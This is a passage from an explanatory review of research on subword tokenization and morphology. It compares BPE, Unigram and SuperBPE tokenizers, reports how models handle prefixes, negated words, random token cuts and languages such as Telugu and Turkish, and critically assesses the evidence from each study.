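Bostrom and Durrett had done this in 2020 for BPE and Unigram. For each method, they trained one model on English Wikipedia and one on Japanese Wikipedia, all with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and the same settings. On English words with at least two morphemes, 62.2% of Unigram's cuts fell on a morpheme boundary, compared with 38.6% of BPE's. Both methods missed most of the boundaries, largely because they store common complex words as single tokens.

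The Unigram models also scored higher than the BPE models on every task. In English the differences were small: 89.3 against 88.2 on question answering, 82.8 against 81.4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 90.4 against 90.2 on finding names. In Japanese question answering, the Unigram model scored 54.4 and the BPE model 42.1.

The better boundaries may not explain the difference in results, because BPE and Unigram also differ in other ways. BPE keeps the intermediate products of its merges in its vocabulary even if they hardly ever occur on their own. Bostrom and Durrett counted about 1,500 more of these nearly useless entries in the BPE vocabulary than in Unigram's. Japanese is written without spaces, so there the two methods can also disagree about where words begin. Because of the cost, Bostrom and Durrett trained only one model per tokenizer and language, so some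 of the difference could be due to chance.

In 2022, Gow-Smith and colleagues tested a smaller change that lets tokenizers use the same token for a stem wherever it appears. Most tokenizers attach a space to the next token, but they made every space a separate token. They trained models on English Wikipedia with the original and changed versions of BPE and Unigram. The original Unigram split "unsaturated" into `un`, `sa`, `tur`, `ated`, while the changed version split it into `un`, `saturated`.

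The space tokens made the training text about 60% longer and lowered performance on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, where the changed Unigram scored 78.4 and the original 81.5. Gow-Smith and colleagues therefore also trained versions that cut words in the new way and then delete the spaces. These did at least as well on GLUE as the originals and gave the best results on complex words. Without the spaces, however, the model's input no longer marks where words begin and end, which is tolerable for classification but not for a model that has to write text.

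The table compares the originals with these space-free versions after the same number of training steps. The first column of scores measures how well the cuts match morpheme boundaries in the rare derivatives from the DagoBERT study. The other two show results on the topic tests from the "superbizarre" paper. All are F1 scores out of 100.

| Tokenizer | Match with morpheme boundaries | arXiv words | Reddit words |
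|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 38.6 | 70.2 | 66.6 |
| BPE, changed | 48.0 | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Unigram | 61.1 | 71.4 | 67.8 |
| Unigram, changed | 69.2 | 72.3 | 68.8 |

Better boundaries came with a gain of about one point on each test for Unigram, but for BPE, boundary matching improved even more and the test scores did not change. Splitting rare derivatives better evidently doesn't guarantee classifying them better, even with the same kind of tokenizer and the same training text. Unigram's gain is statistically significant across fine-tuning runs, but Gow-Smith and colleagues, too, had the resources for only one pretraining run per model. They also failed to reproduce Unigram's advantage over BPE in judging whether one sentence follows from another, one of the tasks on which Bostrom and Durrett had found it.

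### Unigram in Telugu

English has fairly simple words, so a morphological vocabulary might help more in a language like Telugu, which strings several endings onto a stem. In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) trained 72 small BERT-style models for Telugu, Hindi and English. Some used ordinary BPE or Unigram. For others, a program first cut the words into morphemes, and BPE or Unigram then built its vocabulary from the pieces. One of these programs was Morfessor, which learns from raw text how to segment words.

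These are the average Telugu scores over all tasks at the largest vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens:

| Tokenizer | Ordinary | Words first cut by Morfessor |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 65.8 | 67.3 |
| Unigram | 77.3 | 75.6 |

Splitting words into morphemes before tokenizing raised BPE's score by 1.5 points and lowered Unigram's by 1.7. Replacing BPE with Unigram, without splitting words into morphemes first, raised the score by 11.5 points.

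Vemula and colleagues found that models tended to do better at identifying parts of speech, names and grammatical structure when their Telugu tokenizers matched morpheme boundaries more closely. The correlation was moderate, and it remained after they accounted for the choice between BPE and Unigram. They found no such effect for classifying texts or judging similarity. This makes sense, because Telugu endings mark things like tense and number, which a model needs more for analysing a sentence than for guessing its topic. But most of the words in their boundary test are inflected forms (7,458, against 634 derivatives), so the result is only weak evidence about derivatives like "superbizarre". They call the statistics preliminary because they compared only 18 tokenizers.

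Nobody has explained why Unigram did so well. Vemula and colleagues checked whether it produced fewer tokens or used them more evenly, and neither measure predicted performance. Unigram's lead over BPE is also many times larger than in Bostrom and Durrett's English experiments, and ordinary BPE barely beat a tokenizer that cuts Telugu into single characters. Something may have gone badly wrong with BPE on Telugu in this setup, in which case the comparison would exaggerate Unigram's general advantage.

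A model can also learn its own cuts. For *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models in 18 languages to segment words and predict text at the same time. One type of model quickly learned some English morphemes. It first cut "reaping" into "rea" and "ping", and 750 training steps later into "reap" and "ing". In Tamil, however, it cut a test word correctly early in training and incorrectly later. The cuts of another type, which can also join several words into one unit, rarely matched morpheme boundaries in any language. If morphemes were always the best units for predicting text, these models should have learned them more consistently.

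### Tokens longer than a word

Hofmann later co-authored *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase et al., 2025), which presents a tokenizer for much larger models. SuperBPE runs ordinary BPE until the vocabulary has, say, 180,000 tokens, all of them words or parts of words. It then allows merges across spaces for the last 20,000, so that "by the way" or "in the long run" can become a single token.

Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with the same vocabulary size and amount of computation. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% over 30 tasks, compared with 39.8% for the BPE model, and needed 27% less computation to process the same text. It did better on 25 of the tasks, with the largest gains on multiple-choice questions, and clearly worse on one, predicting the last word of a passage. By 2026 the method was well known enough that the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes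 a model with an ordinary tokenizer, treated SuperBPE tokenizers as a separate class when comparing how compactly tokenizers encode text.

The SuperBPE paper cites the "superbizarre" study for the idea that a model may benefit from units that belong together in meaning, but its approach is otherwise nearly the opposite. The "superbizarre" study recommended splitting rare words so that a model can work out their meaning from the parts. SuperBPE adds single units for common phrases and chooses them by frequency, with no information about morphemes. It still uses ordinary BPE inside words, so it can still split a rare derivative in the wrong place.

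## Tests on larger models and across languages

Most of the evidence that bad splits make rare derivatives harder for a model to understand comes from BERT and models of about its size, which interpret text but don't generate it. Larger generative models were trained on far more data and might have learned to handle bad splits. The tokenizer clearly hinders them when they have to write a new prefixed word, but they do surprisingly well with badly split words in most other tests.

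### Forming words from definitions

Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely*, gave models a definition and had them write the word. For the definition "Not lightfast", the only correct answer is "unlightfast". They used the prefix "un" and the suffix "ly" in English, and the prefix "in" and the suffix "ment" in French. In each language, the prefix and suffix attach to the same adjectives, so differences between stems can't explain the results. Some of the adjectives were real and others, such as "orionful", were invented. Each prompt began with five solved examples.

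BLOOM-7.1B, an open multilingual model, got 26.2% of the prefixed forms of real French adjectives right, and 56.0% of the suffixed forms. It sometimes chose the right prefix but attached it incorrectly, as in "incgrandiose" and "in-onirique". CroissantLLM, a bilingual model, and Llama-2-7B also tended to do worse on prefixes than on suffixes, though Llama-2 did best overall.

Lerner and Yvon give the same explanation that Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze gave for BERT's trouble with prefixes. These models' tokenizers mark tokens at the start of a word, while BERT's marks those inside it, but the effect is the same. To write "tiktoker", a model can copy the token for "tiktok" from the definition and add "er". To write "untiktok", it needs a different token, and it must have learned that the two tokens stand for the same letters. Many stems have no word-internal token. For example, BLOOM's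 tokenizer splits "pluvial" into `pluv`, `ial`, but "unpluvial" into `un`, `pl`, `uv`, `ial`.

Models can learn the connection from data. Lerner and Yvon took strings that have both a word-initial and a word-internal token and checked whether the two had similar vectors. For 76.3% of BLOOM-7.1B's word-initial tokens, the closest word-internal token was the one with the same letters. In CroissantLLM, this share rose from 55.2% after 300 billion tokens of training to 71.9% after 3 trillion. Prefix scores tended to rise with this share, though the correlation was only 0.34 for CroissantLLM. Even 300 billion tokens is dozens of times more text than BERT's whole training corpus, so BERT had much less chance to learn the connection.

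Lerner and Yvon then put a space between affix and stem in the examples, so that the model would answer "un pluvial". Accuracy became nearly perfect for every model, including small versions of BLOOM that had scored close to zero on prefixes. But this format makes the task much easier. All five examples contained the affix needed for the answer, and the space meant the model only had to write "un" and copy the adjective unchanged from the definition.

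The models did much worse on the same kind of examples without the space, so they struggled with joining the prefix to the stem. The stem doesn't have to be a single token, since "pluvial" is still split into `pluv` and `ial` in the spaced version. Apparently it helps that the model gets the same tokens for the stem in both places. This favours the view that DelBERT gained from familiar stems, and not just from cuts at morpheme boundaries.

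### Recognizing negated words

Models seem to have less trouble understanding affixes than attaching them. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, Llama-2-13B and Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, whether English words such as "unintended" contain a negation. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. The table covers 2,089 words with a negative affix, first in their normal spelling and then with a hyphen, as in "un-intended".

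| Model | Affix has its own token | Negation recognized | Affix has its own token, with hyphen | Negation recognized, with hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 65.8% | 76.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 75.0% | 85.5% | 96.8% | 94.8% |

In normal spelling, the tokenizers failed to keep the affix intact in a quarter to a third of the words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "anticlinal" into `antic`, `l`, `inal`. The models still recognized most of the negations, and Truong and colleagues found no significant correlation between keeping the affix intact and answering correctly. Many of GPT-4's 235 errors had little to do with tokenization. About 40% involved words like "detach" and "descending", in which the affix reverses an action or a direction, and it is debatable whether this is negation.

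Many of these words are well established, so a model may have learned that "immortal" is negative without analysing its parts. If the model stores the meaning of the whole word, splitting it badly does little harm. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence about words like "superbizarre", whose meaning a model has to work out from the parts.

Hyphens, which also worked best for BERT, helped every model and raised Llama-2's score by almost 19 points. However, part of the task is telling real affixes from lookalikes, such as the "de" in "deserve", and the hyphen in "un-intended" already marks the affix as real. Truong and colleagues also give hyphenated scores only for words that are negated, so the scores don't show whether hyphens cause false alarms.

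They also attached affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly". GPT-4 recognized only 43.4% of the negated ones, and Flan-T5, the best of the three models, recognized 62.7%, even though the tokenizers kept the affixes whole. Most of the errors involved affixes like "para" and "re", which are negative in some words and not in others, so the low scores are partly due to the test. Still, keeping an ambiguous affix whole is evidently not enough for a model to interpret it when the stem is an invented word.

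### Cutting ordinary text at random

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split entire prompts into tokens at random without changing the text or the vocabulary. They tested three models tuned to follow instructions on 20 benchmarks, including trivia, science and mathematics. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Qwen kept 90.8% even when each character was a separate token.

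Models without instruction tuning seem much more fragile. When Zheng and colleagues gave them text cut into characters, the models wrote nonsense full of spellings like "Yoou" and "haviin". But the Llama model without instruction tuning correctly repeated oddly cut words 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the tuned version (92.0%). Neither version could reliably tell an oddly cut word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both versions identify the words but take them for typos, which the untuned model then imitates.

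Better splits can still make a large difference. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes `100`, `000`, `0`. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, the way people place commas, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% with no further training. As in the DelBERT experiment, the model and vocabulary stay the same and only the splits change to match the structure of the input. The model has also almost certainly never seen a given pair of ten-digit numbers before, so it has to compute the answer from the parts.

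English is a favourable case for random cuts. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. With random cuts, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. The losses were greater in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. Longer inputs can't fully explain the losses, because on science questions most of the loss remained when the random and normal versions had almost the same number of tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi didn't separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of how much text the models had seen in each language. They also left Tamil, Telugu and seven other languages out of the main comparison, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters.

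Ghosh and Jyothi recommend fine-tuning on text cut in many different ways. Their best version raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the science questions from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal cuts and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. But the relative loss from random cuts stayed at about 8.6%, so the model got better at the task without depending less on its usual tokens.

None of these benchmarks targets rare derivatives, and their average score could easily hide a problem with such words. Most words in a trivia question are common, and Kaplan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can identify a common word even from a random split. But the model probably has no stored word to identify when it sees "superbizarre". A question also contains other clues, so a model can misread one word and still answer correctly.

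Zheng and colleagues' comparison also does not test whether morphologically valid cuts help, because it compares the usual cuts with random ones, and neither kind follows morpheme boundaries. The random cuts only split the usual tokens further, so if a tokenizer turns "superbizarre" into `superb`, `iza`, `rre`, they cannot restore `bizarre`. A direct test would give a large model rare derivatives with the usual cuts and with morphologically valid ones, as the 2021 study did with BERT.

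### Alignment and performance in 70 languages

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested whether tokenization explains why models do worse in agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string many suffixes together, than in fusional ones such as English, where a single ending often marks several grammatical features. Tokenizers might be cutting agglutinative words away from morpheme boundaries more often. Their measure, MorphScore, is based on how often a tokenizer cuts a word at one known boundary, usually the one between stem and suffix. Across 22 languages, the agglutinative ones scored higher on average, so bad boundaries could not explain the gap. Arnett and Bergen attributed it to differences in the amount of training data.

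Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, extended the measure and compared it with published results on seven tasks. They measured alignment by recall, the share of true boundaries at which the tokenizer cuts, and by precision, the share of its cuts that fall on true boundaries. Recall explained 2.4% of the variation in performance, and precision explained 0.5%. Better alignment correlated with slightly worse performance. Arnett and colleagues say that the results "should not be taken as conclusive", since earlier studies have found conflicting results.

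The negative sign for recall may arise because tokenizers tend to split words most finely in languages that were rare in their training text, and models do worse in those languages anyway. Fine splitting tends to raise recall, since a tokenizer that splits every word into letters finds every boundary. Llama 2's tokenizer had the highest recall, 56%, but a precision of only 13%. Arnett and colleagues tried to account for the amount of training data in each language, but they had only estimates for several models.

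Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, criticize the earlier 22-language analysis. Because MorphScore checks one boundary per word and ignores unnecessary cuts, "gathered" gets full marks when a tokenizer cuts it into eight letters. The Turkish "arabaları", a form of the word for "car", also gets full marks when it is cut into `araba` and `ları`, although `ları` contains two suffixes. Ignoring the other boundaries matters because agglutinative languages have many between suffixes, and tokenizers are especially likely to miss those. In Hungarian words with at least three morphemes, the tokenizer that Poelman and colleagues tested cut at 71% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 44% of the others.

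They also object that Arnett and Bergen tested three explanations for the gap on different sets of languages, with only three languages in every set, and changed tokenizers and training data between tests. The gap shrank in the last test, but any of these changes could have caused that. Poelman and colleagues would keep the languages and tokenizers fixed, use texts with the same content in every language, check all the boundaries in each word and choose a measure of performance that is comparable across languages.

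The 70-language study fixes only some of this. Precision penalizes unnecessary cuts, but the study treats everything after the stem as a single suffix, so it still ignores boundaries between suffixes. It also compares existing models, which differ in much more than their tokenizers, so better boundaries could help without showing up in the correlation. When Vemula and colleagues trained their own Telugu models, better alignment went with better scores on grammatical tasks.

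The 70-language result is evidence against choosing a tokenizer by its alignment score alone. But it has little bearing on how BERT handles rare derivatives, because the words are mostly inflected forms and none of the models is of BERT's type.

### Invented adjectives and the mental lexicon

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze later turned from tokenizers to how a larger model, GPT-J, forms derivatives. In a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, written with Leonie Weissweiler and David Mortensen, they studied nouns ending in "ity" and "ness" to find out whether GPT-J works by rule or by analogy. They compared it with two much simpler models from cognitive science, both fitted to adjectives and nouns from GPT-J's training data.

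The rule-based model applies the most reliable general pattern that fits a new adjective, for instance that words ending in "tive" take "ity". The analogical model stores all the known pairs and bases its choice on them, giving more weight to adjectives that sound like the new one. Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings and checked how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

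For the regular endings "able" and "ish", rules and analogy predict the same nouns, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. For the less regular endings, the analogical model's predictions matched GPT-J's more often than the rule-based model's did. The difference was clear for "ous", but for "ive" it was smaller (68.8% against 66.2%) and not statistically significant. The two models differ on the invented word "pepulative", for which the rule predicts "pepulativity". GPT-J and the analogical model both predicted "pepulativeness", in line with the similar word "manipulative", whose noun appears in the training data 1,544 times as "manipulativeness" and 26 times as "manipulativity".

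This version of the analogical model counts every occurrence of a word. Another version, which counts each distinct word only once, came closest to the choices of 22 native speakers. The table shows how often each model chose the noun that most of the speakers preferred.

| Ending | Analogical model, each word counted once | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| able | 100% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| ish | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
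| ive | 76.0% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| ous | 64.0% | 50.3% | 40.0% |

People apparently generalize over the words they know, while frequent words count for more in GPT-J. GPT-4's choices matched people's even less closely on the irregular endings. But Hofmann and colleagues had to prompt GPT-4 for its choice directly because they couldn't access its probabilities, so the last two columns aren't strictly comparable.

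They also compared GPT-J with people on rare real words. People find a word like "precancellation" familiar even if they have rarely seen it, because they recognize its parts. On average, they rated rare words with recognizable parts as more familiar than other rare words, whereas GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities. In Ravindran's *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert*, Pierrehumbert concludes that people have a sort of mental dictionary and language models don't, so the models can't spot known words inside complex ones ("LLMs absolutely do not do that").

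That seems too strong. Training rewards a language model for matching how often words occur, so the model should give a rare word a low probability even if it understands the word perfectly. A familiarity rating measures something different. Hofmann and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that a model's probabilities track how long people take to read words, but this doesn't show that a model that gives a word a low probability has failed to recognize its parts. DelBERT's results also suggest that a model can use a known word inside a rare one, at least when the known word is its own token.

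The PNAS study adds to the earlier picture of storage and computation. How often GPT-J had seen a noun mattered most for endings like "ive", where similar words take different suffixes. For endings like "ish", where similar words take the same suffix, GPT-J was confident even about rare nouns. Stored words thus seem to influence a new form in two ways, through the model's memory of that noun and through the noun's resemblance to others.

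But the study doesn't test tokenizers. Hofmann and colleagues let GPT-J's tokenizer split each word as usual and added up the log probabilities of the pieces. If GPT-J does miss the "cancellation" in "precancellation", the cause could be either how the model stores words or the tokenizer breaking up the stem. Finding out would require giving GPT-J the same words split in different ways.
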